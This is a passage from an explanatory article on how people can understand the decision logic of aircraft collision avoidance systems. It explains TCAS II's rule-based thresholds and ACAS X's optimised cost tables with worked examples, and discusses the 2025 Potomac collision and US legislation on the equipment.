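# How well people can understand the decision logic of automated safety systems, in aviation and beyond

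## What these systems decide, and who needs to understand them

An automated safety system instructs people, or acts for them, when they have too little time to work out what to do themselves. Airliners carry one that tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a collision, tells the pilots to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. The decision logic is the part that turns an estimate of the situation into an instruction. In TCAS II, the system that large airliners must carry today, the decision logic is a set of rules that engineers wrote by hand. In its successor, ACAS X, it is a table of costs that a computer produced by optimisation. This change raises the question of how well people can understand such a system, and how well they need to. The same question arises for cars, trains, ships and nuclear reactors.

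A simple example of the system at work comes from 01:23 UTC on 10 July 2026, when an Iberia Airbus A321 bound for Madrid and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 flying from Madrid to São Paulo were heading towards each other over the Atlantic near the Canary Islands, on the same airway at 36,000 ft. According to *Susto en el cielo de Canarias* (Fernández, 2026), the Airbus crew received a traffic alert and moments later was told to descend, while the Boeing crew was told to climb. The Airbus descended 500 ft before its crew was told to level off, and the Boeing climbed 400 ft before its crew heard that the conflict was over. Both flights continued normally. These details come from SPICA, a Spanish controllers' union, and official findings are still to come. aero.de's *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reported that CIAIAC, the Spanish accident investigation body, has opened an inquiry.

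### The layers of protection and the basic terms

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field some of whose authors helped develop ACAS X, describes three layers of protection against midair collisions. The first is planning. Airspace designers and flight planners keep streams of traffic apart, for instance by giving eastbound aircraft odd altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound aircraft even ones. The second is air traffic control, where controllers give pilots instructions that keep aircraft apart. In less structured airspace, such as around an airfield without a control tower, pilots do this themselves by looking out for other aircraft. These two layers normally keep airliners from getting dangerously close. The last layer, collision avoidance, works mostly within the final minute before a predicted collision.

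In July the first two layers had failed by the time the alerts began. Up in the Sky's *A321 en 787 vlogen op elkaar af boven Atlantische Oceaan* (2026) reports that this stretch of ocean has no radar coverage, so separation depends on agreed procedures, and that both crews had permission to fly at 36,000 ft. Under the odd-and-even convention that is a westbound altitude, and the Airbus was heading north-east. This may not have been the error, because oceanic routes can have their own allocation of altitudes. SPICA, quoted in Diario de Avisos' *Detectan a tiempo que un Airbus y un Boeing iban a chocar* (2026), concludes only that the earlier barriers did not work as intended. The collision avoidance system could still help because it needs neither the flight plan nor the controller. Each aircraft's equipment interrogates the other's transponder, a radio device that replies with identity and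 altitude, and the two systems coordinate compatible manoeuvres over the same link.

Engineers use "ownship" for the aircraft carrying the system under discussion and "intruder" for the aircraft it must avoid. In July each aircraft was the other's intruder. The system issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, or TA, points out nearby traffic and helps the pilots find it by eye, but does not call for a manoeuvre. A resolution advisory, or RA, instructs the pilot to fly, or to avoid, a given range of vertical speeds. One common RA requires a descent of at least 1,500 ft per minute. The direction of an RA, up or down, is called its sense. As an encounter develops, the system can strengthen an RA or weaken it, as it did when the Airbus crew heard "level off". It can also change the sense, which is called a reversal. Some versions of ACAS X, for aircraft that climb and descend less readily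 than an airliner, also issue RAs for turns.

Judging whether such a system is any good takes three more terms. A near mid-air collision, or NMAC, occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The risk ratio compares how likely that is with and without the system:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

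A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it does harm. Katz and colleagues cite simulation studies in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft carried it. If NMACs fall in the same proportion as collisions, the risk ratio is about 0.125.

The remaining term is "nuisance alert", which means an alert in an encounter that was not dangerous. Nuisance alerts distract pilots and wear down their trust in the system, so a designer cannot simply lower the alerting threshold until the risk ratio is acceptable. Much of the difficulty in designing the decision logic is in reducing the risk ratio without causing too many nuisance alerts.

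### From San Diego and Cerritos to ACAS X

Pilots at first avoided each other by eye alone, and the first recorded mid-air collision happened in 1910. Radio, radar and transponders then gave controllers an increasingly better picture of the traffic. Two collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to mandates for a separate onboard system that would work in parallel with air traffic control and guide the crew directly. A new type of transponder, Mode S, made this practical in the 1980s by letting aircraft interrogate one another individually and exchange data such as the direction of a planned manoeuvre.

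The United States now requires TCAS on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kg. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, uses lower thresholds of 19 seats or 5,700 kg. Airlines began equipping their fleets on a large scale in the mid-1990s.

The safety record since then is very good, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the risk of a mid-air collision for a jet transport fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to about one in 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic that is roughly one collision every nine years. Air traffic control, training and procedures all improved over the same period, and the review credits them along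 with TCAS. Collisions are too rare for the accident record to separate the effects of these changes, so the factor of eight given earlier for TCAS had to come from simulation.

The designers of TCAS also fitted it to the aircraft and traffic densities of the 1990s. As airspace filled up, it began to issue many nuisance alerts, especially near busy airports where some pilots keep their distance by eye. Engineers found this hard to fix because changing one rule or parameter could shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were hard to predict, so even a small revision needed long analysis before approval. Researchers in the 2000s therefore proposed deriving the decision logic from a statistical description of encounters and an explicit balance between safety and unnecessary alerts. Their work became ACAS X, which is now an accepted international standard. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS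 on airliners, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu are for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters. In June 2023, RTCA, the American body that writes technical standards for avionics, issued DO-385A, the edition of the ACAS Xa standard that US legislators now cite.

### Where the law stands

A standard does not require anyone to install the equipment, and in the United States the pressure to do so comes from an accident that the existing systems failed to prevent. On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found the probable cause in a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway approach, the failure of the Federal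 Aviation Administration (FAA) to review such routes and act on warnings, and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The board listed the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor because they prevented an effective warning to either crew.

Congress then produced two competing bills on ADS-B, a technology by which aircraft broadcast their own satellite-derived position. Most aircraft in busy airspace must already transmit these broadcasts (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to receive them (ADS-B In), although the NTSB has recommended such a requirement since 2008. The Senate's ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In directly. It passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025. In February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, the House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds required under the fast-track procedure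 (AVweb, *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*).

The House's ALERT Act matters more for decision logic, because it would replace TCAS itself. Every aircraft that must now carry TCAS would have to carry ACAS Xa by the end of 2031, with a possible extension of up to two years. The FAA would first convene a committee of airlines, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and human-factors experts, and then write the rule. The bill would also require a study of whether the FAA can safely lower the inhibit altitudes, below which the system withholds its advisories. It also calls for spoken TAs that include the intruder's clock position, relative altitude, distance and vertical trend.

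The House passed this bill by 396 to 10 on 14 April 2026. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* quotes a statement from victims' families, who objected that the technologies the bill relies on "are not market ready" and that waivers and delays would follow. The bill's text gives the objection some support, because the committee would have to consider the certification timeline for ACAS Xa equipment and whether the components are on sale. The drafters evidently did not expect airlines to have the new system in service soon.

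On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the responsible House and Senate committees announced an agreement in principle. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft required to have ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In, but that the rules for military aircraft were still undecided. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* noted that there was no bill text yet, so it was also unclear whether the ACAS Xa requirement would survive. The military provisions were still unfinished in early December, when the Army postponed its return to helicopter training near the airport (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*). For now, American law still requires TCAS, and the move to ACAS Xa by a set date is only a proposal.

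### Four meanings of understanding

If airlines make that move, pilots, controllers, engineers, investigators and regulators will all need to understand the new logic. Their needs will differ, so it helps to distinguish four meanings of "understanding".

A person may know only what to do when the alert comes. That was all the two crews needed in July. Pilots must follow an RA at once, even if the controller has told them to do something else, and Katz and colleagues note that designers keep the manoeuvres simple so that crews can carry them out under stress. Controllers must also recognise when a crew is following an RA and stop issuing instructions that conflict with it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

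Predicting the system takes more understanding, because it means knowing roughly what the system will do next and where it stops working. TCAS withholds advisories below the inhibit altitudes, cannot detect a glider that carries no transponder, and does not issue an RA when its track of the intruder is too uncertain. These cases can all look the same from the cockpit, because the system is silent in each. A pilot who takes that silence to mean an empty sky has a false mental model, that is, a wrong belief about how the system works. Pilots and controllers need to know these limits. Engineers also need to predict how changing one part will affect the whole system, and being able to read the logic is not enough for that. Anyone with patience can read the rules of TCAS II one by one, but this did not enable its own engineers to foresee how a revised rule would affect the collision risk.

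Investigators have to explain individual decisions after the event. CIAIAC might ask, for example, why the Airbus was told to descend and the Boeing to climb. Broadly, TCAS II selects the direction expected to give the greater vertical separation. But two aircraft that meet in level flight at the same altitude would gain nearly the same separation either way, so the choice probably depended on small differences between their tracks or on how the two systems coordinated. To settle this, an investigator needs recorded data from both aircraft and access to the logic each one carried, and usually the engineers' help.

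Regulators have to decide whether the whole design is justified, and no single encounter can settle that. The July case ended well, but so would many encounters under a system with a mediocre risk ratio. Regulators need evidence from a very large number of encounters, and they have to weigh different kinds of effects against each other. In the ALERT Act's study of inhibit altitudes, for example, the FAA would have to weigh fewer near-collisions against false or overlapping alerts, new training, and the effect on pilots and controllers in the busiest phases of flight. Engineers share much of this burden because they produce the evidence that regulators judge.

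A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A pilot can follow every RA correctly and be unable to predict any of them. A regulator can approve a table of costs based on its results even if nobody can say why a particular entry has its value. The change from TCAS II to ACAS Xa may therefore help some people and hinder others. Pilots will notice little difference in what they must do, because ACAS Xa chooses from the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS. Justification may become easier, since the designers had to state their trade-offs openly. It is less clear whether prediction and explanation will. So each of the tasks that follow, from tracing how a system reaches an advisory to deciding who may override it, has to be judged by which of these four kinds of understanding it gives, and to whom.

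## How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II runs its decision logic about once a second for every nearby aircraft that reports its altitude. It first applies a series of tests to determine whether the aircraft is a threat. If it is, TCAS II picks a sense and then the weakest RA in that sense that will keep the two aircraft far enough apart. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European organisation for air traffic management, gives the threshold for each step, so a reader can work through a simple decision with pencil and paper.

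The logic has few inputs. Each transponder reply gives the intruder's distance and altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing that hardly affects the decision. TCAS II calculates the intruder's vertical speed from the time it takes to move between reported altitude steps, which are 25 or 100 ft apart, depending on the intruder's equipment. It has no information about either pilot's intentions, so it assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at their present speeds and, unless it has a reliable estimate to the contrary, that they are on a collision course.

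### Deciding whether an intruder is a threat

The logic begins with the time left until the two aircraft are closest. In its simplest form this is

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

TCAS II can issue an RA when this time falls below a limit of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. A limit in seconds works better than one in miles because closing speeds vary so much. Two airliners that meet head-on at a combined 900 knots cover 7.5 nautical miles (NM) in 30 seconds, while an airliner that overtakes another at 36 knots closes only 0.3 NM.

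But an overtaking aircraft at 0.3 NM is already too close, since a small turn could bring the two together well before the 30 seconds are up. TCAS II therefore reduces the range before dividing it, using a distance called DMOD:

modified time = (range − DMOD² ÷ range) ÷ closing speed

Between 10,000 and 20,000 ft, DMOD for an RA is 0.8 NM and the time limit is 30 seconds. With this formula, the head-on pair reaches the limit at 7.6 NM, only slightly farther apart than before. The overtaking pair reaches it at 0.96 NM, more than three times as far apart as before.

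An intruder that passes this range test must also pass an altitude test. It passes if it is already within a set vertical distance (600 ft at most altitudes), or if the two aircraft are projected to reach the same altitude within the time limit.

The projection also causes unnecessary alerts. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and plans to level off 1,000 ft below another aircraft, which is normal and safe. When the pilot is still 1,500 ft below it, the projection puts the two aircraft at the same altitude in 30 seconds, so the pilot may receive an RA. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts come from encounters in which the aircraft were safely separated on purpose.

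The designers added exceptions to reduce this number. If ownship is level, for instance, the time limit for reaching the same altitude drops from 30 to 22 seconds. In the example, the crew of the level aircraft would get no RA until the climbing aircraft was 1,100 ft below, and by then the climbing aircraft would normally have begun to level off. Another exception suppresses the RA if the aircraft will pass more than DMOD apart horizontally. It stops applying when either aircraft manoeuvres, because the estimate of that distance is then unreliable.

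EUROCONTROL gives the following thresholds for RAs and the time limit for TAs. The last column, which the guide calls ALIM, is the vertical separation that an RA should achieve.

| Ownship's altitude | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | RA time to same altitude if ownship is level (s) | DMOD (NM) | Vertical threshold (ft) | ALIM (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 | no RA | no RA | no RA | no RA | no RA |
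| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 | 20 | 18 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 | 20 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 | 22 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

Longer time limits would give the pilot more warning but produce more nuisance alerts. TCAS II issues TAs using similar tests with wider thresholds, so a TA normally precedes an RA by 10 to 15 seconds. If an intruder manoeuvres suddenly, the RA can come without a TA first.

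### Choosing the sense and the strength

Suppose ownship and the intruder are both flying level at about 15,000 ft, with the intruder 100 ft higher and 30 seconds left before their closest approach. The intruder passes both tests, so TCAS II must choose a sense. The logic projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and compares the vertical separation each would give at closest approach. Katz and colleagues explain the method with a similar encounter.

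Both projections assume that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. The acceleration takes about 3.1 seconds, which leaves 21.9 seconds at the full rate:

height change = (½ × 25 × 3.1) + (25 × 21.9) ≈ 590 ft

Descending about 590 ft adds to the existing 100 ft and gives about 690 ft of separation. Climbing the same distance must first close the 100 ft gap, so it gives only about 490 ft. TCAS II selects the downward sense because it gives more separation.

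TCAS II then selects the RA that disturbs the flight least while still achieving ALIM, which is 400 ft at this altitude. "Do not climb" would leave ownship level and only 100 ft below the intruder, which is too little. A descent at 1,500 ft per minute gives the 690 ft already calculated. A descent at 2,500 ft per minute would give more than 1,000 ft, but 1,500 ft per minute is enough, so the RA is "descend".

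The logic repeats the calculation every second and can revise the RA. If the pilot responds too slowly or the intruder also descends, TCAS II can call for a faster descent at once, or in some cases reverse the sense. If the aircraft are separated by ALIM before they reach their closest point, it weakens the RA to "level off", though not within the first 10 seconds. This weakening probably explains the second instruction to the Airbus crew near the Canary Islands. At 36,000 ft ALIM is 600 ft, and the Airbus had descended 500 ft while the Boeing was climbing.

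### Why readable rules became hard to understand

The logic is harder to follow if the intruder in the example is descending at 500 ft per minute instead of flying level. In 30 seconds it will be 150 ft below ownship's present altitude. A climb would then give about 740 ft of separation and a descent about 440 ft, so TCAS II would normally choose to climb. But a climb would take ownship through the intruder's altitude, and in this case TCAS II makes an exception and chooses the sense that avoids crossing, provided that it still achieves ALIM. Since 440 ft is more than the ALIM of 400 ft, the RA is again "descend".

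If the intruder descends at 600 ft per minute, a descent would give only about 390 ft of vertical separation, so the exception no longer applies and the RA is to climb through the intruder's altitude. A difference of 100 ft per minute in the intruder's descent rate reverses the instruction to the pilot. If the intruder reports its altitude in 100-ft steps, the only sign of this difference is that the steps arrive 10 seconds apart instead of 12. EUROCONTROL notes that about a quarter of the aircraft seen by Mode S radars still report in 100-ft steps.

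The full logic has many more rules of this kind, and any of them might alter these results:

- TCAS II can delay an RA that crosses the intruder's altitude if the aircraft are still at least 600 ft apart vertically, or 850 ft if both are climbing or both descending.
- When two equipped aircraft approach each other vertically from well apart, it first issues "level off", because the pilots probably intend to level off anyway.
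- Some aircraft cannot climb fast enough at high altitude or in the landing configuration, so their installations block "climb" RAs there. Installers usually fix this in the hardware, so two aircraft with the same rules can give their pilots different instructions.
- When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the one in the lower altitude band normally adopts the longer time limits of the other. But each takes ALIM from its own altitude.

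Each of these rules has a sensible purpose and none is hard to read, but it is difficult to know which of them will apply together. EUROCONTROL warns that although the parameters are strictly defined, the logic is so complex that its exact behaviour is hard to predict in real time.

The rules accumulated as engineers corrected faults found in testing and in service. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) describes the early part of this history. The first mandatory version, 6.02, came into use in 1993. Version 6.04 reduced nuisance alerts, but both versions had a safety problem with unnecessary crossing RAs, so 6.04a had to replace both by the end of 1994. Version 7 then included more than 300 changes to the tracking of intruders, the decision logic, and the displays and spoken alerts.

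Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, tested the new logic on about two million simulated encounters, which Chludzinski says was necessary because a fix for one type of encounter often made the logic perform worse in others. A main change in version 7 allowed TCAS II to reverse an RA even when the other aircraft was also equipped. The simulations soon produced encounters with several reversals, most of which ended in an NMAC (judged here by vertical distance alone). The laboratory suspended its analysis while the developers looked for the cause, and the next release allowed only one reversal per encounter between equipped aircraft. The people who wrote the reversal rules had evidently not foreseen the problem, although they could read every line of the rules.

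Version 7 was still a clear improvement. In earlier work the laboratory had collected 30 representative encounters in which 6.04a failed even though both pilots followed their RAs. Version 7 resolved 28 of them when it tracked altitude in 100-ft steps and 27 when it used 25-ft steps, which generally give better tracking. The difference has little practical importance, but few readers of the rules would have guessed that the finer steps would do worse. Seventeen groups of failures remained, and in 14 of them TCAS II caused an NMAC between aircraft that would otherwise have passed at least 250 ft apart vertically. The laboratory judged all 17 either unlikely in real traffic or impossible to fix. The simulated encounters were deliberately severe, so these failures do not show how often TCAS II would fail in service.

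Monitoring in Europe later found more faults. According to the SKYbrary article *TCAS II version 7.1*, the previous version sometimes failed to reverse an RA when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other, and some pilots misunderstood the RA "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 corrected the reversal logic and replaced that RA with "level off, level off".

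By 2014 few people could safely change the rules. The logic is specified in structured text called pseudocode, and Rosenkrans quotes Michael Castle, a systems engineer working under contract to the FAA, as saying that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode." Castle added that some changes had looked very simple but took much longer than the developers wanted. He was presenting ACAS X, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the system it was meant to replace. But Chludzinski, who was not promoting a replacement, had described the same difficulty in a report 15 years earlier.

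Rules that people can read are therefore only partly transparent. They do help an investigator, because TCAS II is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. An expert with the recorded data and details of the installation can work out which tests an intruder passed and which exception decided the sense, and can usually say why that exception exists.

The rules help much less with prediction, as the repeated reversals in version 7 showed. Pilots cannot use them during an advisory either, because nobody can do these calculations in the 5 seconds allowed for a response. Regulators had to rely on simulations, as they would for a system whose logic nobody could read.

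### The low-altitude inhibits and the Potomac collision

Some rules are easy to read, and their effects are easy to predict. Near the ground, TCAS II withholds RAs in stages as height above the terrain decreases. Below 1,550 ft it stops issuing RAs to descend faster, below 1,100 ft it stops issuing RAs to descend, and below 1,000 ft it issues no RAs at all. Below 500 ft it also stops announcing TAs aloud. Each limit is 100 ft higher for a climbing aircraft and 100 ft lower for a descending one, so that alerts do not switch on and off over hilly ground. An airliner descending to land therefore receives no RAs below 900 ft.

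According to EUROCONTROL, these inhibits exist because an RA close to the ground could send the aircraft into terrain or distract the crew at a critical stage of the flight. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes the inhibits as a compromise that also keeps nuisance alerts to a minimum.

The January 2025 collision near Washington happened below the inhibit altitude. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that the airliner was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to accept runway 33 instead. The Army helicopter was then flying south along the Potomac. The airliner's TCAS II issued a TA about 20 seconds before the collision, which matches the time limit for a TA below 1,000 ft, but no RA followed. Wagner concludes that TCAS II worked as designed. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA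 Final Report* says the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

At higher altitudes, a TA develops into an RA if the threat grows, so the absence of an RA gives a pilot some reassurance. Under this rule, an aircraft below 900 ft on an approach gets no RA however close the intruder comes, so the absence of one is no reassurance. Since a TA calls for no manoeuvre, the crew of flight 5342 could only look for the helicopter, at night and in the last moments before landing. If an aircraft descends through 900 ft during an RA, TCAS II replaces the RA with a TA, without a spoken alert and without announcing "clear of conflict", although the intruder may still be a threat.

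ACAS Xa would not have changed this on its own, because it has the same inhibit altitudes. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, it gave the airliner's crew a TA 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II did. According to FlightGlobal, Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, told an NTSB hearing in July 2025 that neither system would have issued an RA with the current inhibits.

Changing the inhibits or equipping the helicopter produced larger gains. When the investigators lowered the RA inhibit for ACAS Xa to 300 ft, the simulated risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. When they instead gave the helicopter a developmental version of ACAS Xr and left the airliner's TCAS II unchanged, the risk fell by more than 50%. Suchy said that the prototype would have given the helicopter crew a TA 73 seconds before the collision. How the crew would have responded is less clear, because AVweb reports that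 they believed they already had the airliner in sight. The TA might have made them look again, or they might have assumed it referred to the aircraft they were already watching.

These results are a good reason to reconsider the inhibit altitudes, but they come from the circumstances of one accident. They don't show how many unnecessary RAs a limit of 300 ft would cause on ordinary approaches, or how often a crew would follow one at a height where a descent is dangerous. Wagner's presentation proposed that the board make two recommendations to the FAA on lowering the inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa. The NTSB also recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026). The FAA would still have to choose an altitude, and to do that it also needs evidence from approaches that end safely.

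## How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X chooses an advisory using a table, rather than by putting the intruder through a series of tests. The table gives a penalty for each RA in each situation, and for issuing no RA. Once a second, ACAS X looks up the penalties for the current situation and selects the option with the lowest one. A computer fills in the table during development, so most of the calculation is finished before the aircraft takes off.

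### The model behind the table

To calculate the costs, the designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

A state describes the situation at one moment. Katz and colleagues list the five variables that make up a state when the system issues vertical RAs:

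- the difference in altitude between ownship and the intruder
- ownship's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the RA already in force, if there is one
- the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, written τ (tau)

In an MDP the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be one of the variables. The list includes the RA in force because the model could not penalize a reversal without it. The last variable, τ, stands for all the horizontal motion, which a climb or descent does not control. This keeps the table small enough to compute, but a head-on encounter and a slow overtake share an entry if their five values are the same.

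The actions are the available RAs and "no RA". The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after each action. TCAS II assumes straight flight and a fixed pilot delay. In the ACAS X model, the intruder can accelerate up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The pilot's delay also varies, and a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each second.

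ACAS X scores results with rewards, nearly all of which are penalties that engineers usually call costs. An NMAC, which the model treats as a collision, carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA carries a smaller one. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes a small reward for ending an alert and a further penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's present vertical speed and the speed that the RA requires. This penalty favours RAs that disturb the flight less.

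Michael Castle, the FAA contractor whom Rosenkrans quotes on TCAS II, illustrated the scale with a cost of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. Suppose that the probability of a collision is 0.005 without an alert and 0.0005 with one:

no alert: 0.005 × 1 = 0.005

alert: 0.0005 × 1 + 0.01 = 0.0105

Silence is cheaper, so ACAS X issues no alert. In a more dangerous encounter, an alert might reduce the probability from 0.05 to 0.005:

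no alert: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

alert: 0.005 × 1 + 0.01 = 0.015

In the second encounter, alerting carries the lower penalty. The alert removes nine-tenths of the risk in both encounters, but the first was not dangerous enough to justify it. With these weights, an alert is justified only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.01.

### Working backwards from the collision

The example leaves out the option of waiting and alerting later if necessary. To compare alerting now with alerting later, the computer needs the cost of each future state. It calculates these costs by starting at the moment of the possible collision and working backwards, a method called dynamic programming.

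Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and choosing the cheapest actions from then on. Then

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s′) = the lowest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, such as 0.01 for a new alert. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. When τ reaches zero, no decision remains, so V is 1 if the aircraft are in an NMAC and 0 if they are not.

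*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the calculation with a grid in which each column is a moment in time and each row is an altitude relative to the intruder. A collision occurs only in the middle row of the last column. Suppose that without an RA, the aircraft has an 80% chance of staying in its row and a 10% chance each of drifting one row up or down. With a "climb" RA, it has an 80% chance of rising one row, a 10% chance of rising two rows and a 10% chance of staying in its row. A "descend" RA has the same probabilities in the downward direction.

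One step before the possible collision, an aircraft in the middle row faces a penalty of 0.8 if it gets no RA. A climb carries a penalty of 0.11, made up of 0.01 for the alert and 0.1 for the chance that the aircraft fails to rise. A descent carries the same penalty, so the lowest penalty available, and therefore the value of this state, is 0.11. For an aircraft one row higher, no RA carries a penalty of 0.1, because the aircraft may drift down into the collision, while a climb carries only the 0.01 for the alert.

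The computer can now calculate the costs for the middle row two steps before the collision. If the system waits, the expected cost is

(0.8 × 0.11) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.09

Issuing "climb" now adds a penalty of 0.01. The only remaining danger is that the aircraft fails to rise in either step, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is 0.02, so an immediate climb is better. The computer stores the totals for both choices and moves on to the next column.

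This procedure accounts for every path the aircraft could follow without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the full problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe. Their model needed up to 10 million states, and an ordinary desktop computer of the time produced the table, which took up about 300 MB, in about 10 minutes.

### From the table to an advisory in flight

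In flight, the system first estimates which state it is in. TCAS II uses a single best estimate of where the intruder is and how fast it is moving. ACAS X keeps several weighted estimates, which spread out when its measurements are poor and move closer together when the measurements improve. It looks up the costs for each estimate, interpolating between the nearest entries, and then takes their weighted average.

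This changes what happens in borderline cases. With TCAS II, a difference of 100 ft per minute in the intruder's descent rate could reverse the RA. Suppose that ACAS X gives a descent rate of 500 ft per minute a weight of 0.6 and one of 600 ft per minute a weight of 0.4, and that the table contains these costs:

| RA | Cost if the intruder descends at 500 ft per minute | Cost if it descends at 600 ft per minute | Weighted average |
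|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Climb | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

"Descend" is better if the more likely speed is the true one, but ACAS X selects "climb" because descending would be much worse if the less likely speed were true. A small change in the weights can still reverse the choice, but only when the two expected costs are nearly equal, so neither choice is then much worse than the other.

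The averaging is an approximation because the computer calculates the table as if the true state will always be known. The system accounts for uncertainty about the state only when it looks up the costs in flight.

The system then adds online costs, which depend on information outside the five variables. One example is height above the ground, which ACAS Xa uses to apply the inhibit altitudes it shares with TCAS II. Other online costs reflect the limits of a particular aircraft or prevent an RA that would conflict with the other aircraft's. After adding these costs, the system selects the action with the lowest total. In one of Castle's examples, the cost was 0.8 for no alert and 0.1 for "level off", so the system issued a "level off" RA.

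ACAS Xa uses the same costs to decide when to issue a TA. According to EUROCONTROL, it issues one when the costs are moving towards the point at which it would issue an RA.

### Why it sometimes waits or stays silent

Engineers examine the finished table by plotting it, typically with τ on one axis, relative altitude on the other, and a colour for the best-scoring action at each point. Katz et al. and Kochenderfer et al. show such plots for simplified versions of the system, and the plots in both papers have a gap where most people would expect an alert.

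The gap lies just before the collision. With less than about 5 seconds left and no RA yet in force, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost, even if the aircraft are about to collide. Neither a climb nor a descent can take effect in time, so an alert would add its own cost without changing the outcome. If the probability of a collision is 0.9 either way, the expected cost is 0.9 without an alert and 0.91 with one.

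Staying silent is reasonable if an alert would be useless, but Castle's weights also favor silence when an alert would help a little. If the alert reduced the probability of a collision from 0.9 to 0.895, it would prevent one collision in every 200 such encounters, yet it would still cost more than silence (0.905 against 0.9). Most passengers would surely want the alert. The cost of 0.01 is meant to discourage nuisance alerts, and an alert seconds before a likely collision is hardly a nuisance. Castle's weights are only an illustration, but anyone who judges the real ones has to check what they imply in the rare cases where a collision is likely, as well as in ordinary traffic.

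TCAS II has a similar restriction, since one of its rules for reversals does not apply in the last 4 seconds. Its designers included this restriction because, as EUROCONTROL explains in its handbook, a reversal that late gives the pilot little chance to respond correctly. The gap in the ACAS X plot instead resulted from the costs and probabilities, without anyone writing it in, and the engineers had to work out the explanation afterwards.

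The plot by Katz and colleagues has another gap much earlier in the encounter, when both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude. Although they are on course to collide, the system waits because it is not yet clear which of them will end up higher. Suppose that an RA issued now would leave a collision probability of 0.012, because the intruder may drift in the same direction. With the alert, the total cost is 0.022. If the intruder's direction is expected to be clear in 5 seconds, and an RA in the opposite direction would then leave a probability of only 0.004, the total cost of waiting is 0.014, including the later alert. Waiting therefore has the lower cost, even though the system will probably still issue an RA.

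Holland and colleagues illustrate the effect this can have on a pilot with a simulation of a common type of encounter. The pilot's aircraft was descending while an intruder without a collision avoidance system climbed and then levelled off 500 ft away. TCAS II issued an RA to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed it to a climb, and finally changed it to level flight. ACAS X issued a single "level off" RA slightly later. The pilot already intended to level off, so this RA did not disturb the flight.

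### What a person can inspect

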